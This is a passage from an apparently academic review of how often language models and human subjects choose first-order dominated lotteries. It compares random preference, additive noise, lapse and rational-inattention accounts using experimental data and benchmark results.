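The results for city populations weaken the character interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Differences in values can't explain this disagreement about Denver's population, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to structured confusion. They also acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture from errors that are correlated across options. Each ranking in their model has its own noise, so a good fit doesn't support the error-free version of random preference.

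Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the error-free version. They call it the "general random utility model", using "random utility" in the broad sense. Their test needs no dominated options. If 80% of draws rank A above B and 80% rank B above C, then at least 60% of draws do both, and by transitivity those draws rank A above C. In general,

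$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - 1.$$

A menu of seven options must meet further conditions of the same kind. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven moral principles. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. Only 13 sets were compatible with any mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each passed on five of their twelve sets, Grok 4.1 Fast passed on three, and Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on none.

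When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models passed. This is weak evidence for a mixture of rankings, because averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, and a model that chose each option half the time would pass easily. A study that pools prompts before testing may therefore find a mixture that no individual set of choices supports.

The 47 failures are a problem for pure random preference with one stable distribution. They are less of a problem for persona mixtures in general, because each pair of moral violations is a different prompt and may bring out a different mix of characters. Unlike the inequality, the zero-rate prediction doesn't assume that the mix stays the same across pairs, so dominated options are a useful test even for a model whose characters shift with the wording.

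### One draw for the whole comparison

The proof assumes that a single ordering ranks both options. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives a reason to doubt that a model works this way. When a model has to think of an object in a game of twenty questions, it never settles on one. Each answer only rules out the objects that don't fit, and the paper suggests that the model's role stays open in the same way.

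If the answer is a single token, the model doesn't have to commit to a character first. The probability of the label for the $90 ticket is an average over the characters, so if every character gives it zero, the average is zero too.

The assumption matters when a comparison involves more than one draw. Suppose a researcher asks for the value of each ticket in a separate conversation and counts the ticket with the higher valuation as the choice. A character with r = 0 values the $90 ticket at $45, while one with r = 0.5 values the $100 ticket at only $25. If r is drawn separately for each ticket from the same range as before, the rate at which the $90 ticket gets the higher valuation rises from 0% to about 39%, even though every character prefers more money and none makes a mistake. Something similar could happen within one long answer if the model assessed the first ticket as a cautious character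 and the second as a gambler, although the text it had already written would tend to keep it in the same character.

### Characters who prefer less

The proof also fails if some characters don't want more money. Suppose a share q of draws come from a character that always prefers less, and the rest come from monotone characters. Then

$$P(B) = (1-q) \cdot 0 + q \cdot 1 = q.$$

A 3% dominated-choice rate could therefore mean that three conversations in 100 bring out such a character. This is plausible, since Marks and colleagues describe training as weighing hypotheses about the assistant, including that it is malicious or that it is sarcastic, and a sarcastic character might well recommend the worse ticket. If q doesn't depend on the prizes, the rate is the same whether the dominated ticket pays $99 or $10, whereas under constant-scale additive noise the rate would differ.

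Characters modelled on ordinary people could also violate dominance on some menus without preferring less money in general. *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* (Bruner, 2008) cites experiments by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which people systematically chose dominated lotteries constructed in a particular way. One such construction starts with a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $10. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from $10 to $12 makes a better lottery, and moving 5 points from $100 to $95 instead makes a worse one. The worse lottery has two high prizes and one low prize, while the better one has one high prize and two low ones. A model that had learned to imitate these people might choose the worse lottery here and still never take the $90 ticket.

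On the mean-risk menus that Buchanan and Foster used, random preference predicts a zero rate of dominated choices only if no character likes risk enough to prefer the dominated portfolio.

### Errors in carrying out the choice

A model may simulate a character with sensible preferences but fail to carry them out correctly. Marks and colleagues stress that a model's simulation of the assistant is limited by the model's abilities, and note that models sometimes state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If such a model simulated a character who wanted as much money as possible, it might choose a ticket paying $9.11 over one paying $9.90 at the same odds, which is a dominated choice even though the character's preference is monotone.

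Softmax sampling at any temperature above zero also rules out a rate of exactly zero, so for a language model the account can only predict a very low rate. The theory doesn't allow for errors, so how low is a matter of judgment. Similarly, for human subjects, *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) reports that random preference can't account for the few dominated choices people make, which is why later versions add lapses.

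### Many characters or one changeable character

Suppose a model splits 60/40 between the sure $40 and the $100 ticket but never picks the $90 ticket in 100,000 samples. That result can count against constant-scale additive noise, but even then it is much weaker evidence for a persona mixture.

The random-r example could describe either one character whose taste for risk fluctuates or a large cast of characters, each with a fixed r, one of whom appears in each conversation. If r has the same distribution in both cases, the predicted choice probabilities are the same on every menu, including zero for dominated options. Echenique and Tserenjigmid draw the same distinction for people, where random choice can come from a varied population or from one person whose preferences change.

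Asking for two choices in the same conversation can help show whether r stays fixed within it. Suppose the model first chooses between a sure $40 and the $100 ticket, and then between a sure $45 and the same ticket. A character with a fixed r who takes the $40 must also take the $45. If r changed between the questions, the model would take the $40 but then choose the ticket over the $45 in about 13% of conversations. Finding no such reversals would suggest that r stays fixed, but the first answer is in the model's context when it gives the second, so the model may just be staying consistent with it.

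A single character's taste for risk could also last for one conversation and change in the next, so even genuine persistence wouldn't show whether one character or several are responsible. Answers that have nothing to do with money would help distinguish the two. If several characters are responsible, the conversations in which the model gambles should also tend to differ from the others in tone or opinions, whereas a change in one character's taste for risk needn't affect either.

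## Lapses, mixed accounts and the human experiments behind them

Pure random preference rules out the dominated choices that people occasionally make in experiments. The simplest explanation is that people sometimes lapse, perhaps because their attention has wandered.

### One error rate for every choice

In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Harless and Camerer (1994) compared theories of risky choice on 23 data sets, which required an assumption about mistakes. According to *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999), Harless and Camerer assumed that everyone has a fixed preference and picks the less preferred option with the same probability, e, on every pairwise question.

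This constant-error model is the same as a fixed preference with lapses. A random choice between two options is wrong half the time, so an error rate of e corresponds to a lapse probability of w = 2e.

Researchers can estimate e by asking the same question twice. A person changes their answer if they make a mistake on exactly one of the two occasions, so the reversal rate is

$$r = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e).$$

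This makes the model easy to test. The reversal rate on pairs without a dominated option estimates e, and the dominated-choice rate should equal that estimate.

### Thirteen dominated choices out of 920

Loomes and Sugden ran the best-known test in 1998. They gave 92 students at the University of York 45 pairs of lotteries, and then the same 45 again after a short break. In 40 of the pairs, the students chose between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the other five, one lottery dominated the other, usually by shifting 5 percentage points of probability from the worst prize to the best.

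In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010), the students changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 repetitions of the safer-or-riskier pairs (18.4%). They chose the dominated lottery in 13 of 920 choices (1.4%).

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a reversal involves two choices and a dominated choice is only one. A reversal rate of 18.4% implies an error rate of about 10%. At that rate, the students would have chosen dominated lotteries about 94 times, roughly seven times as often as they did. So the error rate can't have been the same for both kinds of pair.

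Additive noise with a constant scale also predicts too many dominated choices. Loomes and colleagues point out that the lotteries in the dominance pairs mostly had closer expected values than those in the other pairs, so noise should have caused at least as many mistakes in the dominance pairs. That argument isn't decisive on its own, because the noise acts on utilities rather than expected values. A student who dislikes risk could be almost indifferent between a safe lottery and a riskier one with a much higher expected value. But when Loomes and Sugden tested Hey and Orme's additive-noise model, it also predicted more violations of dominance than the students committed.

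Random preference has the opposite problem, because it can't explain even 13. Loomes and Sugden also found other regularities that none of the three models could explain when combined with expected utility theory.

The 1.4% figure applies to pairs in which the dominance was fairly easy to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) found in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* that most people chose the dominated gamble in a pair where the dominance was less obvious.

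### Random preference with lapses

The natural repair is to combine random preference with lapses. With probability w, the person chooses at random. Otherwise they draw a preference ordering and follow it. Ignoring ties, the probability of choosing B over A is

$$P(B) = (1-w)\,p(B \succ A) + \frac{w}{2}.$$

If A dominates B and every ordering is monotone, the first term is zero and the dominated-choice rate is w/2. The 13 violations in 920 choices therefore imply a lapse probability w of about 2.8%. If the choices were independent, the 95% interval for w would run from about 1.5% to 4.8%. The interval should be wider because the choices came from only 92 people.

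If lapses at the estimated rate were the only source of variation, the students would have changed their answers on about 2.8% of repeated pairs. They changed them on 18.4%, so most of the reversals must have another cause. In this model, the students drew different orderings on the two occasions.

Similar arithmetic applies to a language model that splits 70/30 between two options when neither dominates. If lapses make it pick the $90 ticket over the $100 ticket 3% of the time, then w is 6%, and removing the lapses changes the split only to about 71/29.

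Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared the models more formally in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*. They used data from two groups of 46 people who each answered 90 pairwise problems, and tested various combinations of random preference, additive noise and constant error with expected utility and with rank-dependent theory. In rank-dependent theory, the weight a person gives to a prize depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible prizes. The best-fitting model combined random preference with lapses and rank-dependent theory. Lapses became less frequent as people gained experience, and Loomes and colleagues later took the 2002 results to suggest that such pure errors are uncommon.

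The effect of experience is a reason not to apply the human lapse rate to language models. The students could get used to the task over dozens of questions, but a model that answers each question in a fresh conversation gets no practice.

### Evidence that favours other error models

Other human data support this combination less well. Carbone and Hey reanalysed an experiment in which 80 people answered 100 pairwise questions on each of two days. They tested two versions of each of nine theories of preference, one with a constant error rate and one with additive noise, and fitted each version to each person separately. Under a constant error rate, the best-fitting preferences are those that mispredict the fewest of the person's choices, and the share they mispredict is the estimated error rate.

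The constant-error versions generally fitted better overall, but for many individuals additive noise fitted better under almost every theory of preference. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for a single best error model for everyone would be "seriously misleading". They didn't include random preference in the comparison. Their result also doesn't overturn the 1998 rejection of constant error, because an error rate that fits someone's choices between safer and riskier lotteries can still predict far too many dominated choices.

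Dolan, Oluboyede and Roberts (2005) tested the models outside the laboratory in *Testing models of stochastic choice in health state valuation data*. They used interviews in which members of the British public valued 13 states of health, and valued them again about ten weeks later. The states varied in pain, mobility and three other respects, so some dominated others. The researchers treated the state a person valued more highly as the one that person would choose.

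The 216 people with usable data reversed 25% of these implied choices, which corresponds to an error rate of 14.8%. Reversals were less common between states further apart in the person's ranking, which contradicts a constant error rate. Dolan and colleagues take this as support for additive noise, but random preference would also predict it, because two states far apart in most of a person's orderings will rarely change places.

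Their test of whether everyone shares one error rate mistakenly uses the error rate in place of the reversal rate, so the predicted distribution of reversals per person centres on about 11 out of 78 instead of about 20. With the correct rate, only about three people should have had fewer than 11 reversals or more than 29, but 58 did. The data therefore still contradict a shared rate if the implied choices are independent. They aren't fully independent, because one unusual valuation can reverse up to 12 comparisons at once. This would make the number of reversals vary more between people even if they all had the same tendency to make mistakes.

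In the second interview, people valued the dominated state more highly in 344 of 7,415 comparisons, or 4.6%. That rate is about three times the rate among the York students, but the interview is a weaker test of random preference because people valued the states one at a time and may have drawn a different ordering for each.

### The pattern as the dominated option gets worse

A single dominated-choice rate isn't enough to identify its source, because a researcher can usually adjust both the noise and the lapse probability to match it. The accounts' predictions differ when the dominated option gets worse. In the table below, each ticket pays its prize half the time, and the alternative is always the $100 ticket. The chooser is risk-neutral, and every account except pure random preference is set to give a rate of 3% for the $90 ticket. The last column assumes a lapse probability of 2%.

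| Prize on the dominated ticket | Additive noise | Random preference | Random preference with lapses | Additive noise with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 41% | 0% | 3% | 41% |
| $90 | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| $80 | 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| $50 | below 0.001% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

Under additive noise, the rate of dominated choices falls towards zero as the prize gets smaller. Under random preference, the rate is zero for every prize, and adding lapses gives a low rate that doesn't depend on the prize. If noise and lapses both operate, the rate falls at first and then levels off at w/2.

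Distinguishing additive noise from lapses takes the fewest samples with the $99 ticket. In 20 samples, additive noise predicts about eight dominated choices and lapses predict about one. With the $80 ticket, additive noise predicts dominated choices 0.1% of the time and lapses predict them 3% of the time, so separating the two reliably would take a few hundred samples.

A flat rate would count against constant-scale noise, but it wouldn't establish random preference with lapses, because three other models also predict it. The first is the constant-error model, which differs in predicting the same error rate when neither option dominates, a prediction that failed in 1998. The second is Blavatskyy's model, in which the noise shrinks with the gap in a dominance pair. The third is a mixture of personas in which a small minority prefer less money.

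Adding an $80 ticket to the $90 and $100 tickets would help distinguish lapses from the choices of a character who always prefers less. A lapse is equally likely to produce a choice of the $80 or $90 ticket, whereas the character would always choose the $80 ticket.

### Can a lapse term rescue any theory?

A single dominated choice refutes pure random preference. With lapses added, the theory can seem impossible to refute, because even if 100 of the York students' 920 choices had been dominated, this would have implied only a lapse probability of 22%.

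A single lapse rate for all menus is much more restrictive than a separate rate for each. It requires the $99 ticket and the $50 ticket to be chosen equally often. It also never makes a dominated option the majority choice, because even a person who always chose at random would pick it only half the time. So lapses can't explain the pair in which most of Birnbaum and Navarrete's subjects chose the dominated gamble.

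A flat lapse rate also restricts choices in which neither option dominates. Someone who lapses 6% of the time must pick every option in every pair at least 3% of the time, however unattractive it is. Suppose a language model picks the $90 ticket over the $100 ticket in 3% of samples, but takes a sure $1 over the $100 ticket only once in a thousand. The sure $1 isn't dominated, since the ticket might pay nothing, but hardly anyone would prefer it. A flat lapse rate couldn't produce both figures.

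Carbone and Hey accept that the error rate could differ between people or between classes of question, but they say that some constancy is necessary to keep the spirit of the assumption. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden let lapses become rarer with experience, which is a modest relaxation because the model still makes a prediction about every menu. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, argues that models of randomness are substantive hypotheses that researchers can often test in their own right. The constant-error model is a good example, since it fit the York data badly.

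### Additive noise after a check for dominance

Defenders of additive noise can also amend their model. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people first edit a choice and discard any obviously dominated option. Loomes and colleagues acknowledge that such a step would remove the excess dominated choices, since noise would then affect only the remaining options.

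If people occasionally failed to notice that one option dominated the other, they would still make a few dominated choices. If they missed it one time in ten, and on those occasions chose with the noise in the table's first column, they would pick the $99 ticket 4% of the time and the $90 ticket 0.3% of the time. The rate still falls as the prize gets smaller, but it is so low at every prize that researchers running a small experiment could easily mistake it for a low lapse rate.

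Menus without dominated options can avoid this problem. In *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) recruited 138 students and compared two kinds of bet. The safer bet offered a 90% chance of £10 to some students and a 65% chance to others, while the riskier one offered a 25% chance of £40. Each student chose between each of their bets and each of four sure sums, from £4 to £10, and four long shots, which offered a 10% to 25% chance of £60. They made every choice at least three times.

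People choose a bet less often as the alternative improves, and more noise makes that decline more gradual. If each bet has its own independent error, the noisier bet should show the more gradual decline whether the alternatives are sure sums or long shots. Butler and colleagues found that the safer bet seemed less noisy than the riskier one against sure sums but noisier against long shots.

Random preference can explain this. When a person's taste for risk changes, their valuations of a safe bet and a sure sum move together, so the choice between them stays fairly stable. The choice between a safe bet and a long shot varies more because the person's valuations of the two move apart. Butler and colleagues found that Blavatskyy's version of additive noise could also account for the pattern, but Wilcox's contextual utility could not.

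Loomes and colleagues tested a similar prediction by asking people to state, six times for each lottery, the sure sum they valued as much as the lottery. On other occasions they asked for the chance of winning €120 that people valued as much. With independent errors, a lottery that produces more scattered sums should also produce more scattered chances. Under random preference, if a person's orderings differ only in their taste for risk, the riskier lottery should produce more scattered sums but less scattered chances. They conclude that the usual additive-noise assumptions are inappropriate for such experiments. This is a stronger objection than the dominated choices alone because it can't be explained by a check for dominance. They also found systematic departures from transitivity that they say no model of errors can explain.

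### When attention is costly

People may also choose a dominated option because finding out which one is better isn't worth the effort. Economists call this *rational inattention*: the chooser weighs the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it, and stops while still uncertain. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that with a standard measure of information cost, the best strategy produces choice probabilities in a generalised logit form.

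Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, applies the idea to a chooser who doesn't know which label goes with which option. This chooser never knowingly takes a strictly dominated option, but still has a positive probability of choosing one, because the information needed to rule it out completely isn't worth acquiring. If the chooser knows what each prize is worth and only has to find out which label marks which ticket, Engh's rule reduces to the logit formula of the additive-noise account, with the difficulty of getting the information needed to tell the tickets apart in place of the noise scale. The dominated-choice rate therefore again falls as the prize gets smaller.

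In some versions of the theory, some options have no chance of being chosen. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that when the chooser knows the actions but is uncertain about their payoffs, many options are typically not considered and never chosen.

Choice shares observed under one set of prior beliefs can't distinguish rational inattention from additive noise, because rational inattention can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model in that case, as Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*. Changing those beliefs can help distinguish them. If an experimenter truthfully tells people that the better ticket is usually on the left, inattentive people should choose the dominated ticket more often than before when the better one is on the right,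 whereas a fixed utility with independent noise predicts no change.

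## How often language models choose dominated options

In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, each of the twelve models most often chose the dominating portfolio in every pair. This result does not show how often they would choose the dominated one if asked repeatedly.

### Twelve models and a one-letter answer

Seven of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read their logits. These are Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 14B. The other five are OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, every model had to answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

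The model was asked which of two options it preferred for its annual financial portfolio. The options came from a grid of 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

Buchanan and Foster gave each open-weight model 680 dominance prompts, including versions with the two options swapped, and read the exact logits for A and B from a single pass through the network per prompt. They could get only sampled answers from the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they asked about each menu 20 times at temperature 1, using at most 400 menus. Google's service returned token probabilities, so one query per menu was enough.

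Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other wordings, a terse list of figures and a more neutral phrasing of the question, and the monotonicity scores stayed perfect. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion. Both versions kept the perfect score, although this is less surprising because the training menus included about 2,000 dominance pairs.

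The models were less consistent on sets of three portfolios. With the original wording, up to 4% of these sets produced a cycle in the open-weight models, and with one of the other wordings, 11% did in Gemma 2. Sampling error can't explain these cycles, because the logits are exact. Additive noise with the same distribution for every option can't explain them either, so they are a small piece of evidence against that account. They aren't necessarily evidence for random preference, because a network's valuation of a portfolio might shift a little with the numbers next to it.

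### What a perfect score leaves open

To correct for label bias before scoring a pair, Buchanan and Foster take the log-odds of A over B in the original order, Δu, and in the swapped order, Δu<sup>mirror</sup>, and halve the difference:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

A constant bias towards "A" adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels out. The score then depends only on the sign of Δz, so the three imaginary models below would all score 1.000.

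| Imaginary model | Picks the better portfolio when it is A | Picks the better portfolio when it is B | Dominated-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Barely leaning | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Biased towards "A" | 98% | 12% | 45% |

The biased model has a preference of 1 unit of log-odds and a bias of 3 units toward "A", so it usually answers "A" even when B is better. The correction removes the bias and leaves a positive gap.

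Treated as a single chooser, the York students in Loomes and Sugden's experiment would also have passed, with a score of 1.000, even though their 13 dominated choices are inconsistent with pure random preference. Even if all 13 had fallen on one of the five dominance pairs, 93% of the 184 choices on that pair would have gone to the better lottery.

For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the score puts a loose upper limit on how often they chose the dominated portfolio. A model that chose it often would, on some menus, have done so in at least half of its 20 answers. Suppose a model chose the dominated portfolio at the same rate on each of 400 menus, and each menu's score depended on 20 independent answers. At a rate of 20%, the model would still have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. The rate would have to exceed about 23% for that chance to fall below 5%.

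Counting how many of those 8,000 answers picked the dominated portfolio would give a much tighter limit. If none did, the rate would almost certainly be below 0.05%. Buchanan and Foster report the score but not this count.

Any count of dominated choices would also have to handle answers that were neither A nor B. These made up about 3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's across the experiment's two-option menus, and Buchanan and Foster exclude them when estimating choice probabilities. If the true rate of dominated choices were 1%, how researchers treat these answers could affect the estimate more than the dominated choices do.

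### Zero out of 1,260

Another of Buchanan and Foster's results looks more like a rate. They showed each of the seven open-weight models 180 dominance pairs in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same label both times. A model that chooses by content should switch labels when the portfolios switch places. All the models did so every time, so the count was zero out of 1,260 (95% confidence interval 0% to 0.3%). In the same test, the models chose the same label both times in 14% of pairs with a trade-off between risk and return.

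This result rules out a model like the biased one in the table, which would have answered "A" in both orders, but not the one that barely leans towards the better portfolio. Buchanan and Foster count the label with the higher logit as the choice, so a model that gave the better portfolio a 60% chance in both orders would also contribute a zero.

The upper limit of 0.3% therefore applies to the share of pairs in which position determines the top-scoring label. It doesn't limit how often sampled answers would pick the dominated portfolio, because the test didn't sample answers. Testing thousands more pairs would narrow the interval but still wouldn't measure that rate.

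Even a sampled rate from these menus would be hard to interpret, because mean-risk dominance doesn't imply first-order dominance and the prompt doesn't give the distribution of returns. If a model assumes that returns are normally distributed, no menu with two different standard deviations contains a first-order dominated option, since the wider distribution always gives a better chance of a high enough return.

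Anyone who dislikes risk would still take the portfolio with the higher expected return and narrower curve, and all twelve models were risk-averse on menus with a trade-off. We would therefore expect perfect scores from their general risk aversion. The scores don't establish that the models recognise dominance as such, or that they would do equally well on lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities.

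### Rationality scores

Some studies instead test whether a model's choices as a whole fit a utility function. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to someone else, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran 100 sets of 25 tasks for each version at temperature zero.

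They then scored each set by how closely it fitted some utility function that increases with both goods. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the 347 people who did the same tasks. Its scores stayed high at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 but dropped when the researchers expressed prices differently or asked the model to pick from 11 ready-made bundles.

Someone can get a high score of this kind and still often make dominated choices. Suppose asset A pays $1 per point and asset B pays 50 cents per point, but only one of them will pay, with equal chances. Putting 20 points in A and 80 in B gives an even chance of $20 or $40. Putting 60 in A and 40 in B gives an even chance of $20 or $60, which is better in the first-order sense. Someone who always put 80 points in B, whatever the prices, would make a dominated choice whenever B was this expensive. Their choices would still get a perfect rationality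 score, because they fit a utility function that gives more weight to B.

### Dominated choices at the ends of a price list

A *price list*, which compares one gamble with an ordered series of sure amounts, comes closer to a direct test. If the sure amounts run from the gamble's lowest payoff to its highest, one option first-order dominates the other in the first and last rows.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used such a ladder to see how attitudes to risk change with the stakes. At the lowest stakes, the gamble pays $5 or $15 with equal probability, and 41 sure amounts run from $5 to $15 in steps of 25 cents. Nobody who wants money should take the sure $5, because the gamble pays at least that much and might pay $15. They also shouldn't gamble when offered a sure $15. The researchers presented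 each row 50 times at temperature 1 and repeated the ladder at higher stakes, up to a gamble worth $10 million on average.

The data therefore include 100 dominance choices per model at each level of stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues don't report these choices separately, because they use the whole ladder to estimate the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount at which a model is equally likely to choose the sure amount or the gamble.

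The end rows would be most useful for measuring lapses. At a sure $5, the gamble is worth $5 more on average, the largest gap in its favour on the ladder. Random preference predicts almost no dominated choices there, and so does additive noise unless it is very large. A model that lapsed 6% of the time would still choose wrongly in about 3 of the 100 samples.

When they compare models across scenarios, however, Mikaelson and colleagues leave out any ladder on which a model went against the obvious choice at the ends. They treat such answers as failures to do the task, not as genuine preferences. This is sensible for a study of risk attitudes, but it discards the answers that a dominance test would count. Between the older and newer generations of seven model families, the number of discarded ladders fell from 16 to 6. The researchers also discarded ladders for other reasons, such as answers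 that switched back and forth as the sure amount rose, so these counts don't measure dominated choices.

One model, Qwen3 8B, seems to have chosen a dominated option systematically. In a set of plain money gambles, it took the sure amount on every row of the ladder when the gamble paid either nothing or twice its average value. The sure amounts ran between the gamble's two payoffs, so the bottom row was apparently a choice between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning $8 in one case, and $400 in another.

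Neither additive noise nor lapses would normally make a dominated option the usual choice. A general preference for less money is also unlikely, because the same model was close to risk-neutral in a gamble of the same shape over abstract tokens and scored perfectly on Buchanan and Foster's menus. More plausibly, the model misinterpreted this version of the task or reacted to its wording.

In scenarios that don't involve money, an end row may not contain a dominated option. One scenario in Mikaelson and colleagues varies how many of every 100 decisions an AI system may make without human review. In an answer they quote, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over an even chance of 80 or 10, explaining that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. For such a model, even a guaranteed 10 isn't worse than the gamble, so choosing it wouldn't be a mistake.

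### Models that give the same answer every time

Dominated choices can help identify why a model's choices vary only if those choices do vary, and in several recent models they vary very little. Mikaelson and colleagues measured this variation by having models choose between a single gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. Neither option is dominated, because every sure amount lies between the gamble's two payoffs. Each model answered 50 times at each of the eleven amounts, at temperature 1.

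The table shows how much each model's certainty equivalent varied between repeated runs and how much it shifted when the researchers changed the format. All figures are in tokens.

| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Shift when amounts appear together or separately | Largest shift between answer formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.022 |
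| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

A lower standard deviation means steadier choices. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models, but the standard deviation they report for it is about nine times that of the next model.

They also tested fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. With a few exceptions, each generation chose more consistently than the last and was closer to risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A value of about 9.5 means that the model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but prefers a sure 10 to the gamble. GPT-5.6 takes the sure 10 almost every time, even though the gamble is also worth exactly 10 tokens on average.

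Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. In support, they found that earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them reason before answering. In realistic scenarios and token gambles for money, 35% of GPT-4o's explanations for choosing the option with the higher expected value ignored the story around the numbers, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's.

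A model that follows this rule correctly never chooses a first-order dominated lottery, and neither does any expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less. The model would choose one only if it made an arithmetic mistake, and such mistakes seem to be rare. Mikaelson and colleagues used other language models to classify the reasons given in 13,538 answers that went against expected value. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's deviations, except in Zhipu AI's GLM family, where it reached 11%.

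In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) sampled 20 models ten times per condition at temperature 1 and found a related divide. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as an expected-payoff maximiser would, and gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were generally less decisive and much more sensitive to the order of the options. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference.

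Ten samples are enough to reveal differences of this size, but if a model chose dominated options 3% of the time, ten samples would include no such choices about three times in four. None of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models reasoned before answering, and one, Claude Haiku 4.5, is in the conversational group. Written calculations of expected value therefore can't explain the twelve models' perfect scores, and those scores may not predict how reasoning models behave.

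### Why steady models are hard to test

Suppose a model gambles in all 50 samples when the sure amount is 9 tokens, and takes the sure amount in all 50 when it is 10. If the model's certainty equivalent is 9.5, the utility gap is half a token in both cases. Under additive noise with logit errors, 50 samples without a reversal are compatible, at the 95% level, with any noise scale from zero to about 0.18 tokens.

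Suppose the model chooses between the original gamble and a dominated version that pays 18 tokens instead of 20. The utility gap is about one token, so additive noise predicts a dominated-choice rate of at most 0.5%. The lapse account also predicts at most about 0.5% if the model made no stray choices in 550 samples across the eleven sure amounts. Random preference predicts zero. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, a researcher would need about 600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dominated choice, and seeing none would be compatible with all three accounts.

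Making the two gambles more alike doesn't solve the problem. If the dominated version pays 19.9 tokens, additive noise with a scale of 0.18 predicts that the model will choose it about 43% of the time, which would be easy to detect. But the model's earlier choices are equally compatible with a scale of 0.005, which predicts fewer than one dominated choice in 10,000. To get a firm prediction from the additive-noise account, researchers must estimate the noise scale using trade-offs on which the model's answers vary.

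Some recent models still show such trade-offs. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched gradually from the gamble to the sure amount as the sure amount rose, while most other models switched abruptly. A model that answers consistently on one gamble may not apply the same rule to every gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it accepted sure amounts about 8% below the average.

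Claude Opus 5 is another candidate, because it sometimes gives opposite answers to the same question. In one scenario, it managed a pension fund and had to choose between a certain annual return of 5% and an even chance of 12% or 2%. It took the certain return in one sample and the gamble in another, with a detailed argument each time. Researchers could estimate the noise scale from many such answers and then offer the same gamble against a dominated version that returns 11% or 2%. Claude Opus 5 should sometimes choose the dominated version if additive noise caused the disagreement, and never if the disagreement came from different attitudes to risk.

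## What token probabilities say about the rate

Buchanan and Foster recorded the logits of their seven open-weight models. These logits determine exactly how often each model chooses a dominated option, but they don't report those rates. They do report how each model trades return against risk, which is enough to predict a rate for any pair of portfolios.

### From fitted preferences to predicted rates

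Combining their utility, V = μ − βR, with their assumption about how utility maps onto logits gives the log-odds of choosing A over B at temperature 1:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B) - \beta(R_A-R_B)\big], \qquad R = \mu^2+\sigma^2$$

As before, β measures risk aversion and κ converts utility into logits. The expected return μ and the standard deviation σ are in percent.

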